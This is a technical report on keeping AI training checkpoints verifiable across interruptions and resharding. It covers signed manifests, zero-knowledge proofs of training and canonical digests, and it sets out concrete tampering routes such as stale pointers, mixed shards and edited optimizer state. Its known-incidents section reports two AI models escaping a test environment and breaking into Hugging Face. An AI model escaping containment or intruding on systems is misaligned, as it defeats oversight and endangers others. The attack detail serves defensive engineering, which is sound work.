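A developer can use both forms. The job can sign each segment as it ends, and an auditor can then check the chain and sign a SLSA verification summary. The summary gives the artifact's digest, the verifier's identity, the time, the policy applied, and whether the artifact passed. It can also list the digests of the attestations the verifier examined. For a training run, that list could cover only the log of attempts and S₄₆, which commits to the 45 statements before it.

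The policy would have to state the rules for the run, for example that every starting digest matches a recorded ending digest and that the log accounts for every abandoned attempt. The format requires a link to the policy and recommends including a digest of it, which would keep the verifier from quietly loosening the rules afterward.

The summary can also count the artifact's dependencies at each SLSA level, including indirect ones. This would show when a model has good provenance for only its final segment. But the count is optional, and omitting it means only that the verifier makes no claim about dependencies. The count also combines checkpoints with software libraries and all other dependencies, so it would be better for a training policy to require a separate count of segments.

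Under this arrangement, the key for segment statements has to be online, but the auditor's key can stay offline, and a thief who steals the segment key can't sign a summary. The auditor sees when machines failed and settings changed, but competitors don't. SLSA lists keeping build details confidential as one of the format's purposes.

SLSA also warns that a summary offers no protection if the verifier is compromised, for instance by a malicious insider. A summary that the developer signs about its own chain is therefore convenient but adds no assurance. An outside auditor adds the most assurance by checking statements as they arrive. An auditor who doubts S₁₂ in week three can still ask for the checkpoint, which the developer may have deleted by week eleven to free space.

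### Proofs that include earlier proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. If a training step has a valid proof, a verifier relies on the mathematics and the checking software instead of trusting the signer.

A separate proof for each of 100,000 steps would be unwieldy, so some systems make proofs recursive. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 was correct and that a valid proof exists for step 1. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it, so the latest proof covers the entire history. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that works this way. Its proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a verifier 103 milliseconds to check, however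 many steps came before.

Kaizen suits an interrupted run unusually well because the developer needn't fix the number of steps in advance, and every step ends with a commitment to the model and a complete proof of the training so far. The job can resume from the last proven step after a crash, or from an older proof after a rollback. The developer also gains nothing by retrying, because the proof covers every step and there is no random check to evade.

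A recursive proof would fail if the developer replaced a state, inserted an unreported segment or skipped a segment, as long as the change affected the path to the model. The other manipulations still work, because two competing continuations can each have a valid proof, and a developer who stops showing proofs after step 80,000 can keep training. Recursive proofs therefore need the same log as ordinary signatures do.

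*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how compact the result can be. The public sees the digests of the initial and final states, a commitment to the data, a digest of the policy, and confirmation that the run stayed within the policy and its budgets. This is close to a single statement about the whole run, but the proof fails if anyone skips or reorders an update.

The obstacle is the time and memory needed to produce a proof. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights and 16 images per batch. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take more than four years, for a model thousands of times smaller than a large language model. Newer systems are faster, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) still reports two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights,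 about a thousand times as long as the step itself. That figure is for a method that trains only a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Memory use is high because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one such step on a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates 2.9 terabytes in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

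Some newer proofs avoid this overhead by proving less. Xia and colleagues describe one that shows only that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. Its overhead doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but it doesn't show how the developer arrived at the checkpoint, so it can't settle any question about breaks in the run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only the steps and operations that the auditor selects. These proofs fold recursively into a single file of about 200 kilobytes. For a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training.

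The suggested mix of checks costs about $326,000 and includes 10,000 checks of single operations but only ten of complete steps. Making the training exactly repeatable is the larger expense, and brings the total overhead to between 2% and 10%. If 1% of steps are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 steps has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing all of them. If a run of 100,000 steps contains only one wrong step, a sample of the same size has a 99% chance of missing it.

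These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients, with the same rounded arithmetic that GPUs use. Kaizen and the fine-tuning systems avoid this problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the computation they prove differs slightly from an ordinary GPU job.

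*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this with a general-purpose checker that reads a private specification of the training step. The auditor sees only the specification's digest, which the trainer publishes before the run.

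Fixing the specification in advance is awkward for a run that changes partway through, because the specification includes the batch size and the pattern of communication between chips. As with a declared recipe, the trainer would have to either write rules for a failed replica into the specification beforehand, or end the chain at the break and start another with a new specification.

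## How can a checkpoint be altered between being saved and being loaded?

At each break in the run, a checkpoint passes through several programs and machines between the digest of the saved state and the digest of the loaded state, and any of them may change it. A digest computed at the wrong point can certify a state that training never produced.

### From the GPU to storage and back

*MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's account of training on more than 10,000 GPUs, describes saving a checkpoint in two stages. Each GPU worker copies its part of the training state into the server's ordinary memory (host memory), which takes several seconds, and then resumes training. A background process then sends the copy to a distributed file system. Other jobs use object storage, a service such as Amazon's S3 that stores each file as a named object. After an interruption, a loader reads the files and puts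 their contents back on the GPUs.

The job can compute a digest at any of these stages. Each row of the table also misses whatever the rows above it miss.

| Where the job computes the digest | What else it fails to notice |
|---|---|
| GPU memory, before the copy | A wrong result from the training step itself |
| Host memory, after the copy | A change on the way from the GPU |
| Background writer, as it sends the data | A change while the copy waits in host memory |
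| Storage, after the upload | A change during the upload, or in storage before the hash |

Hashing a checkpoint after uploading it is the easiest method to program, but it certifies whatever file arrived, even if it was altered. The sample code in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) works this way. It writes the checkpoint to a file, reopens the file, then hashes and signs the contents. If a storage attacker replaces the file before the code reopens it, the signature covers the attacker's version and every later check passes.

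Loading has a similar weakness. The same paper warns that when a program checks data and uses it later, an attacker can swap the data in between. Yet its sample loader hashes the file and then has PyTorch open it again. The loader also reports the file as intact as soon as it has computed a hash, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. A safer loader would read each file into memory once, compare that copy's digest with the signed one, and load from the same copy.

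A correct file digest doesn't show whether the saving or loading software changed the numbers. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, describes a checkpointing bug that silently added a conversion to the optimizer state. One replica ended up with 64-bit versions of the β constants in the optimizer's running averages, while the others had 32-bit versions, and the files could still have matched their digests.

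The Laguna team found the bug because it periodically hashes the weights on every replica and checks that the hashes match. This check wouldn't expose a doctored checkpoint, though, because only one replica reads the checkpoint at a restart, to avoid overloading S3, and sends it to the rest. All the replicas would start from the same wrong state, so their hashes would still match.

### Pointers, reused names and mixed shards

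A restarting job has to find the right checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes a training library that saves each checkpoint in a directory named after its epoch and step, such as epoch_0_step_20. The library marks the directory as in progress while writing and clears the mark once every component is complete. A link called LATEST points to the newest finished checkpoint. On restart, the library ignores marked directories and resumes from the most recent complete checkpoint.

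These rules handle crashes well, but the documentation mentions no signature on the link or the marker. An attacker who can write to the checkpoint folder could point LATEST at last week's checkpoint, or could put a marker on the newest one. With the marker in place, the job would skip that good checkpoint, resume from an older one, and replace the good one when it reaches that step again, leaving only a warning in the log. The attacker would have changed no weights, and the older checkpoint would still match its digest.

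verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, has an even simpler pointer. It is a text file containing a step number, and the loader checks only that a directory for that step exists. Changing 60000 to 50000 in this file is a complete stale-state attack. To prevent it, the job needs a signed pointer with a sequence number that only goes up, and it has to know the last number from somewhere other than the same storage.

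Names based on step numbers also cause problems after an honest rollback. In the 100,000-step example, engineers abandoned the state at step 70,000 and went back to step 60,000. When the new branch reaches step 70,000, NeMo AutoModel stops with an error instead of overwriting the finished checkpoint. NVIDIA suggests removing the old directory or saving to a new one. If the engineers remove the old directory and reuse its path, a record that identifies states by path will refer to different weights, even though the record itself hasn't changed.

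A large checkpoint can also end up containing files from different saves. The hypothetical 2,048-chip job writes 2,048 files, called shards, at every save. Suppose an attacker replaces shard 900 from step 1,200 with shard 900 from step 1,100. The replacement has the right name, size and format, and its signature is valid if the job signed each shard separately. The job would then load a state that training never reached. An interrupted save could produce the same kind of mixture by accident if the job overwrites old files in place.

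The remedy is to sign the manifest of all the shards' digests as a whole. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoor attacks on language models with a separate memory component, presents a working verifier that authenticates the manifest, recomputes every digest before loading, and rejects missing, extra or modified files. When the researchers installed their attack in a full production checkpoint, the verifier flagged exactly the six arrays they had changed. Those arrays control how the model uses its memory table, but the table itself was unchanged, so checking only the table's digest would not have detected the attack. According to the paper, the verifier can't detect a malicious file signed at the source, a compromised signing system or build pipeline, or changes made after the check.

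A job may keep its state in more than one place, and a manifest must cover all of them. When NeMo AutoModel saves to object storage, only the model and optimizer go there. The random-number state, data position and pointers stay on the training environment's own disks, and the in-progress markers aren't available. NVIDIA therefore recommends a local or shared file system for anyone who needs an exact resume. With a split checkpoint, an attacker could pair unaltered weights with an old data position.

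### When training moves on before the save is finished

Suppose a job takes a snapshot after step 1,200 and its background writer needs several minutes to upload it. By the time the upload finishes, the GPUs are working on later steps and no longer hold the state from step 1,200. The job has to compute the digest from GPU memory before the next update, or from the copy in host memory. If it waits until the upload is complete, only the uploaded files are left to hash.

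A job may be unable to resume from a checkpoint even after its upload has finished. In asynchronous mode, NeMo AutoModel publishes a checkpoint only when the next save begins or training shuts down cleanly. If the job saves every 100 steps and crashes during step 1,260, the checkpoint from step 1,200 is still marked as in progress, even if every file is complete. The job resumes from step 1,100 and repeats 159 finished steps instead of 59.

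This affects the chain as well. If the job signed a segment statement ending at step 1,200 as soon as the upload finished, the next segment would start from step 1,100, and a verifier would see what looks like an unexplained rollback. It is better to hash early and sign late:

1. The job freezes a snapshot in host memory, and nothing may modify it until the save is over.
2. Each writer hashes its shard from the snapshot and uploads it.
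3. A coordinator collects the digests and waits until storage has confirmed every shard.
4. The coordinator signs a manifest with the run's identity, the step number, all the digests and the digest of the previous statement.
5. It uploads the manifest, and only then moves the pointer.

If the job uploads the manifest last, a loader that ignores checkpoints without a valid manifest won't load a partial save as if it were complete. If the job uploaded the manifest first, a crash could leave a valid signature over files that were never uploaded. An attacker who alters a shard during the upload causes a digest mismatch at loading, because the digest was computed from the snapshot.

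*SciCheck* leaves a longer interval because it records checkpoints throughout an epoch but hashes them into a Merkle tree only at the end. Anyone who can write to the disk before then can change an early checkpoint, and the tree will commit to the changed version.

The operator can also choose when a save happens. If even one worker receives a warning signal, NeMo AutoModel saves at the end of the current step and exits. On a shared cluster this preserves work that would otherwise be lost, but it also lets anyone who can send the signal choose the step at which the run stops.

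### State from another machine's memory

Like ElasWave, *Gemini* restores a failed machine's state from a neighbor's memory. Researchers at Rice University and Amazon Web Services presented this recovery system, which is unrelated to Google's models of the same name, at the SOSP conference in 2023. It divides machines into small groups, usually pairs. After every step, each machine saves a copy of its state in its own host memory and sends another to its partner. Gemini uses two buffers, one for the last complete copy and one for the copy in progress, so a crash during a transfer doesn't destroy the complete copy.

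In a test with a 100-billion-weight model on 128 GPUs, a training step took 62 seconds and the copying took less than three. When a machine fails, a coordinating program called the root agent detects the failure within about 15 seconds and requests a replacement. The surviving machines write their copies in PyTorch's file format, which took 162 seconds. The new machine takes over the failed one's position in the job and fetches its state from the partner that the root agent identifies. Training resumes after a warm-up of about four minutes.

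If both machines in a pair fail together, their state is lost and the whole job has to reload from remote storage, where the test system saved a checkpoint every three hours. With 16 machines and two random failures, the chance of this is 6.7%. An untrusted operator can cause it deliberately by switching off both machines in a pair. This forces the job to load an older checkpoint from storage, where it may be easier to tamper with.

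The description of recovery doesn't mention the new machine verifying its partner's identity or checking the state against a digest. The new machine relies on the root agent, which relies on etcd, a shared database where machines report their health and elect a new root agent if the old one fails. Operators can configure etcd to require a certificate from every client. That would protect etcd's records of the machines, but not the transfer of state, which doesn't go through etcd.

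Memory-to-memory recovery is now common. Google's *Gemini* report describes restoring a failed part of the job directly from an intact replica. AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* documents a library with a component that manages in-memory checkpoints and recovery from peers. Another component queries Kubernetes, the software that runs the cluster, for the status of the job's other workers, and holds the workers at a barrier until all have restarted. In this design, the list of legitimate peers presumably comes from Kubernetes. *FailBench* (2026), which compares recovery methods, includes one that copies the state to two peers so that any survivor can supply it. This makes recovery more reliable, but if one peer is compromised, the restored state may come from that peer.

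PyTorch's distributed communication does not authenticate the sender either. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, states that, for performance reasons, this communication has no authorization protocol and sends messages unencrypted. It accepts connections from anywhere and runs the work it receives without checks. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started the job. The policy says these features are for internal communication only. The Debian Linux project's *CVE-2024-48063* describes a reported flaw that lets a remote message run code, and calls it a non-issue because the feature is documented as internal.

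So the transfer usually relies on the network boundary for protection. This may be acceptable for a cluster that runs one job behind a firewall, but it's a weak basis for a statement outsiders are supposed to trust. An intruder on any machine inside the boundary could pose as a replacement worker and receive part of the model, or pose as a partner and supply false state.

A stronger design would authenticate both the machine and the state. When a worker joins, the scheduler could issue it a short-lived certificate naming the job, the worker's position and the current restart attempt. Both sides of a transfer would check each other's certificates before any state moves. The attempt number prevents a machine that left the job from rejoining later with its old credentials. NVIDIA's *Resiliency Features* describes saving checkpoints on each server's own disk, so a returning machine could well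 bring old state by accident.

Certificates don't help if a genuine partner has been compromised. To detect altered state in that case, each worker would hash its own state before a failure and send the digest to a coordinator, and the replacement worker would compare the state it receives with that digest. If the job has no earlier digest and only one copy of the state survives, the replacement has nothing to compare that copy with.

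### Code in the file and changes outside the weights

Many PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code during loading. PyTorch's policy is that users should never load an untrusted checkpoint with the restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, switched off, and it describes that mode as secure "to our knowledge". OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) later reported a flaw in the restricted mode that could let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. The digest check therefore has to come before loading, even in restricted mode.

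Safetensors, a format that can't contain Python code, solves the problem only for the data stored in it. NeMo AutoModel can save weights as safetensors, but it saves the random-number state, data position and step schedule with PyTorch's ordinary save function. An attacker who wants to run code can modify one of these small files instead of the weights.

An attacker can also steer training by editing the optimizer state, without running any code. In Adam, each weight moves by η · m̂ / √v̂ at every step, where η is the learning rate and *m* is the running average of gradients. Suppose η is 0.0001, √v̂ is 0.0001 and β₁ is 0.9, and the attacker adds 0.00111 to one stored value of *m*. Late in a run, when m̂ is nearly equal to *m*, this moves the weight an extra 0.0001 × (0.9 × 0.00111) / 0.0001, or about 0.001, in the first step. The extra movement shrinks by a tenth at each later step, so the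 total is 0.001 + 0.0009 + 0.00081 + … = 0.01, with 90% of it made in the first 22 steps.

The weight files matched their digests throughout, which shows that a digest of the weights alone still leaves a way to change them. Later gradients may push the weight back, so this isn't a complete method for planting a backdoor.

Changes to the data position or the step count are cruder and perhaps harder to notice. An attacker could change the data position to make the model skip chosen examples, or the step count to return the learning rate to an earlier, higher value. All these files together are tiny compared with the weights, so there's no reason to leave them out of the manifest.

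### What the defences cost

Hashing is the most visible overhead. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor working sequentially would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each. That is 500 terabytes, which implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. They didn't measure this, and elsewhere they write that 100 gigabytes can take several minutes, which is closer to half a gigabyte a second.

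A model with a trillion weights, at 12 bytes each, has a checkpoint of 12 terabytes. Hashing it would take:

| Processor cores | At 0.5 GB/s per core | At 1.4 GB/s | At 2.8 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 32 | 12.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 2,048 | 12 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |

The hashing work divides this neatly only because each shard has its own digest. In SHA-256, each block depends on the result of the one before, so extra cores can't speed up a single digest of the whole checkpoint. The table's figures also depend on storage delivering the data fast enough. The loader has to read the data anyway, so hashing it as it arrives adds little time.

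Whether the check is practical depends on how the job spreads the hashing across cores. NVIDIA's example for shared clusters gives a job 300 seconds' warning before its time limit, and the job must finish its last step, hash the checkpoint and upload it in that time. One core can't hash 12 terabytes that quickly, but 2,048 cores sharing the work need only a small part of the 300 seconds. Checking peer copies after every step is more demanding. In the 2023 test, each GPU had 9.4 gigabytes of state, which one core would take 3.4 to 6.7 seconds to hash at the two faster speeds. That fits into a 62-second step if the server has eight spare cores, but not into a step of two or three seconds.

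GPUs can do the hashing too. AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), splits each array of numbers into fixed-size chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of results on the CPU. The record has to include the chunk size, because the same data gives a different digest when the chunk size changes. Spoczynski and Melara aim for less than a millisecond per gigabyte on a GPU. That could only apply to data already in GPU memory, because moving each gigabyte over the 32-gigabyte-per-second connection they describe between host and GPU takes about 31 milliseconds.

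Versioned storage keeps the old version of an object when it is overwritten, and write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting an object until a set date. Both take extra disk space. If the 2,048-chip job saved its 840 gigabytes every 33 minutes for 77 days and kept everything, it would fill about 2.8 petabytes. A two-day lock would need only 73 terabytes, plus space for selected checkpoints kept longer. NeMo AutoModel reuses the directory of an interrupted save, which write-once storage would block, so the directory names would need an attempt number.

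PyTorch's developers apply similar rules to their own software. They refer to the system images in their build service by names that nobody can reassign, and they keep release files off GitHub's release pages because anyone with write permission could overwrite them there. They also build every release from scratch, without cached results, which would be impractical for a training job.

Using separate identities for writing and reading takes mostly administrative effort. The background writer can have permission to create objects but not replace or delete them, the loader can have read-only permission, and a third identity can delete old checkpoints after the lock expires. A thief with the writer's credentials could then add a false checkpoint but not alter a real one. The false checkpoint would still be dangerous if the loader picked the highest step number, so the loader must also require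 a manifest signed with a key that the thief doesn't have.

Tools for signing models cover part of this. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that runs once, on the finished model. It hashes the checkpoint when fine-tuning ends and signs the hash with Sigstore. Before serving the model, it verifies the hash, the signature, the log entry and whether the metadata meets a policy. In a conference talk, Maruseac and Wickens (2025) proposed extending OpenSSF's model signing to datasets and other associated files, all in a single manifest. The same approach would suit a training checkpoint, but the job would have to sign a manifest at every save, without a person present.

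### Telling a fault from an attack

Most alterations are probably accidental. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. The Laguna team traced one case to a single machine after the overall size of the gradients jumped to about a million. The same machine had been used in earlier runs with only subtle symptoms. Any checkpoint that included its errors would have had a valid digest, because the errors occurred before the checkpoint was hashed.

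A simple checksum is enough to catch a bit that flips on a disk or in a cable, but like any unsigned digest, it doesn't stop an attacker.

Where a mismatch first appears helps narrow down its cause. If replicas disagree during training, the cause is probably a faulty chip or a software bug. If a stored shard no longer matches the manifest, something changed it after the snapshot, and the storage service's access log may show who wrote to it. A single flipped bit suggests a fault, while a well-formed replacement shard or a change confined to six related arrays suggests intent. But an attacker could flip a few bits to imitate a fault, so a job should preserve the bad file for investigation instead of just fetching another copy.

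### Known incidents

No public report appears to describe an attacker altering a production run's checkpoint between save and load. In the nearest case, a ByteDance intern interfered with model training in June 2024. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), local media reported that the intern had exploited a vulnerability involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to inject destructive code into a shared model. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an employee for malicious interference, but the claim that the intern had also altered parameters came from social media posts (Fortune, 2024).

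Futurism reported that ByteDance called some of the rumors "seriously exaggerated" and said the interference affected a research project but not its commercial projects or large models. ByteDance later sued the former intern, alleging deliberate sabotage through manipulated code and unauthorized changes, according to Insurance Journal (2024). If the allegations are right, the culprit was an insider with legitimate access to the cluster, whom a firewall would not have stopped.

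In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face (Sherman, 2026). The intrusion began in the company's data-processing pipeline, and Hugging Face was still investigating its impact when Fortune published *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The break-in shows that AI agents can reach the kind of system that stores models and datasets, but it is not evidence that they changed any weights.

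The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a job that loads whatever LATEST points to without checking a digest would not detect an altered checkpoint.

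## How can a checkpoint be verified after it has been resharded or converted?

A job that resumes on a different number of devices has to divide its checkpoint differently, which engineers call resharding. Resharding changes the files and their digests but not the numbers stored in the files, so a digest mismatch at a break doesn't always mean a fault or an attack.

### One matrix in two layouts

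For example, a 4 × 4 weight matrix might contain the numbers 1 to 16 in order, row by row. At first, one device holds the left two columns and another holds the right two. After a break, four devices hold a quarter each.

| Layout | Device | Contents of its file |
|---|---|---|
| Two devices | 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14 |
| Two devices | 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15, 16 |
| Four devices | 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
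| Four devices | 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Four devices | 3 | 9, 10, 13, 14 |
| Four devices | 4 | 11, 12, 15, 16 |

No file in the second layout matches a file in the first. Joining each layout's files end to end doesn't produce a match either, because the first sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and the second begins 1, 2, 5, 6, 3.

Suppose a program rewrites the checkpoint for the new layout. The segment statement before the rewrite refers to a manifest of two files, and the statement after it refers to a manifest of four. This mismatch breaks the chain, and a verifier who sees only the digests can't tell a legitimate rewrite from a replaced checkpoint.

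Many jobs now reshard while loading, so each new device reads the parts it needs straight from the old files. The job can still check the old files against their manifest, but nothing verifies that the loader then cuts and rearranges the numbers correctly. Checking whole-file digests can also make devices read data they don't need. Device 3 needs only half of the first old file, but it must read the whole file to check its digest.

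*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often checkpoints were resharded on ByteDance's AI platform in six months: 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times between stages of training, and 19,844 times for evaluation. That is about 190 a day. Only 5% were for resuming pretraining, but the others matter for attestation too. A safety score, for example, applies to the copy of the model that the evaluators loaded. If that copy and the released model have different digests, someone has to show that they are the same model.

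### Storing tensors independently of the layout

ByteDance's engineers used to write a script for each new kind of layout change. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, divided it again and uploaded a version that suited only one layout. This took 31 minutes on average when pretraining resumed. Two systems from 2024 removed the need for such scripts by describing every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) independently of the devices.

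Universal Checkpointing, which Microsoft has used in training its Phi-3 models, converts checkpoints to a common format. With *N* ways of dividing a model, direct conversion between every pair would take N × (N − 1) programs, or 90 for ten layouts. Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Checkpointing*, replace these with one conversion in and one out. The job saves its files as usual, and the conversion runs only when the layout changes:

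1. *Extract* opens each saved file and writes out the pieces of every tensor separately.
2. *Union* puts the pieces of each tensor together again.
3. *StripPadding* removes filler values.
4. The program saves three files per weight tensor: the weights and Adam's two running averages, *m* and *v*, all as 32-bit numbers.
5. *GenUcpMetadata* works out which region of each tensor every device needs in the new layout, and adds new padding.
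6. *Load* reads those regions onto the devices.

Padding is filler added to make a tensor divide evenly or suit the hardware. If three devices share the matrix's 16 numbers as one long list, each needs room for six, so two of the 18 places hold filler. With five devices, each needs room for four, so four of the 20 places hold filler. A digest that includes the filler therefore depends on the number of devices.

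*Union* needs the closest checking. When several devices hold copies of a tensor, the published algorithm keeps the first copy without comparing it with the others, so a faulty first copy would go into the new checkpoint unnoticed. When devices have each updated their own version of a tensor, *Union* averages the versions, which can produce values that no device held.

Even simply joining shards can go wrong. Models often store the attention matrices Q, K and V as a single tensor. If two devices each hold half of every matrix, their files contain Q₁K₁V₁ and Q₂K₂V₂, and the correct result is Q₁Q₂K₁K₂V₁V₂. A program that put one file after the other would keep every number but break the model by putting them in the wrong order. Universal Checkpointing has special patterns for these tensors.

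To test the system, Lian and colleagues trained a model with 350 million weights for 100 steps and resumed it in ten other configurations. They report that the loss stayed within 0.02 of the original run's and attribute the difference to the order of additions. Their table shows larger gaps, up to 0.038 at the first step after loading and 0.08 at step 180. A gap of 0.038 in one step seems large for rounding alone, so the random state or the batch may also have differed. Matching digests of the reassembled tensors would have ruled out the weights as the cause.

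ByteCheckpoint leaves the saved pieces as they are and adds a shared index. Each entry lists the tensor's name, the piece's starting offsets and lengths, and the file and byte position where the piece is stored. In the two-device layout, the entry for the right half of matrix W would include (W, offsets (0, 2), lengths (4, 2)), which means the piece starts at row 0 and column 2 and is four rows high and two columns wide.

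To load the checkpoint, every worker reads the index and compares the regions it needs with those in the files. New device 3 needs the region with offsets (2, 0) and lengths (2, 2), which is in the second half of the first file. A coordinator collects all the workers' plans and divides the reads among them, so that replicas don't all fetch the same data. The workers then read their parts, exchange the data other workers need, and wait until all of them have finished.

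Optimizer state is harder because many jobs flatten it into one long list before dividing it. Suppose a tensor has three rows and two columns, and two devices each take three of its six values. The first device has one full row and half of the next, which isn't a rectangle. ByteCheckpoint gives this piece two index entries, one for the full row and one for the remaining value.

The index can't replace a signed manifest. ByteCheckpoint computes the index once per session and reuses it for every save, because the layout stays the same while the weights change. The index therefore can't contain digests of the weights, and a signature on it alone would be valid for any checkpoint saved in that session.

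### The data loader and random state

The program that feeds text to the model also has state to divide. ByteCheckpoint saves only one copy of the state that is the same for all workers, such as the dataset paths and sampling ratios. Each worker also has its own position in each data source and its own buffer of text that it has read but not yet put into a batch.

If the number of model replicas stays the same, ByteCheckpoint copies each buffer to its new owner. If the number changes, it splits or merges the buffers so that the job neither drops text it has read nor trains on it twice. This can take much longer than moving the weights. When Wan and colleagues moved a 70-billion-weight model from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800, resharding took 62 seconds for the weights and optimizer alone, and 401 seconds with the rest of the training state included.

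ByteCheckpoint saves each worker's random-number state as a block of bytes. If a job restarts with twice as many workers, there are saved states for only half of them, so the developer needs a rule for creating the rest, and a verifier needs to know that rule.

Some jobs avoid most of this by making the data order independent of the devices. In the experiments in *MoE Pretraining* (2026), a given step uses the same 32 sequences in any device layout, and each process takes a consecutive share of them. The step number therefore identifies the position in the data.

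### How current frameworks do it

The approach is now standard. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, saves each piece of a tensor with the full tensor's shape and the piece's offset. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of a checkpoint saved with each layer split across two chips and loaded across four without a separate conversion.

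With Google's Orbax, for the JAX programming library, each host writes to its own folder. When all have finished, one host merges their descriptions into a single index without copying the data (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, *Orbax*, 2026). To load the checkpoint, the user specifies the shape, number type and division wanted for each tensor, and every host reads the regions it needs.

Resharding also happens without any files. In reinforcement learning, a job repeatedly sends its updated weights from its training layout to its text-generation layout. *NCCL M2N* (2026) describes software that sends the weights directly from one group of GPUs to another. It defines a layout by the tensor's global description, how the processes are arranged, and how the tensor is placed on them.

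These frameworks already record most of what a layout-independent digest would need. *MoE Pretraining* also reports that a checkpoint saved under one layout and loaded under another reproduced every weight and optimizer value exactly, though the test used only a tiny model on four processes.

### Three ways to keep the chain intact

A developer could treat the conversion as a separate build step. It becomes an edge between two nodes in the checkpoint graph, with a signed record that lists the old and new digests, the converter's code version and the target layout. The verifier then trusts the converter and the machine it ran on.

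A second option is to compute a canonical digest, which covers the tensors themselves in a fixed order and number type. A correct reshard does not change this digest, so nobody has to trust the converter, provided that a trusted program computes the digest before and after.

The verifier could also repeat the conversion, which takes little time compared with repeating any of the training. Wang and colleagues report that re-slicing a Llama 2 checkpoint with 70 billion weights from eight-way to four-way tensor parallelism takes about two minutes. But the developer has to keep both checkpoints and let the verifier read the weights.

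| Method | What the verifier trusts | What the verifier needs | Does it cover changes of value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested converter | The converter, its machine and its signing key | One more signed record | Yes |
| Canonical digest | The program that computes digests | Digests from before and after | No |
| Repeated conversion | The verifier's own copy of the converter | Both checkpoints | Yes, if the conversion is repeatable |

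For ordinary resharding, the canonical digest is the best of the three. It also works for a live change like DynaTrain's, where there is no file to convert again, because the chips can hash the tensors in memory before and after the switch.

### A canonical digest for the matrix

Divide the matrix into four fixed blocks of 2 × 2, whatever the devices hold. Each block gets a digest:

- A = H(W, 32-bit float, shape 4 × 4, offset (0, 0), bytes of 1, 2, 5, 6)
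- B = H(W, 32-bit float, shape 4 × 4, offset (0, 2), bytes of 3, 4, 7, 8)
- C = H(W, 32-bit float, shape 4 × 4, offset (2, 0), bytes of 9, 10, 13, 14)
- D = H(W, 32-bit float, shape 4 × 4, offset (2, 2), bytes of 11, 12, 15, 16)

The digest of the whole matrix is H(H(A, B), H(C, D)), the root of a small Merkle tree. With two devices, the first computes A and C and the second computes B and D. With four devices, each computes one. Both layouts produce the same four digests, so the digest of the whole matrix is also the same.

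To get a digest for the whole checkpoint, the job sorts the tensors by name and builds another tree over their digests, with one extra entry covering everything that isn't a tensor. Adam's *m* and *v* are also tensors, so each needs its own name.

The tree also lets a device verify one block without reading the rest of the old file. When new device 3 loads block C, it can check the block against the signed digest using only two other values, D and H(A, B).

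Devices don't always hold whole blocks. If four devices took one column each, every block would be split between two of them, and one device would have to send its half to the other before the block could be hashed. Flattened optimizer state has the same problem at the edges of each piece. The developer can't fix this by changing the block size, because that would change every digest.

The records stay small at full scale. A block of 1,024 × 1,024 four-byte numbers takes up 4.2 megabytes, so the 840-gigabyte checkpoint from the earlier example has about 200,000 blocks. Their digests total 6.4 megabytes.

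Each item in the digest prevents a particular confusion:

| Item | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Tensor name | Two matrices of the same size trade places |
| Shape | A program reads the 4 × 4 matrix as 2 × 8 |
| Number type | The bytes for 1.0 as a 32-bit float also mean 1,065,353,216 as an integer |
| Global offset | Blocks move to other positions in the matrix |
| Full list of names | A tensor disappears, or an extra one appears |
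| Non-tensor state | The step count, schedule, data position or random state changes |

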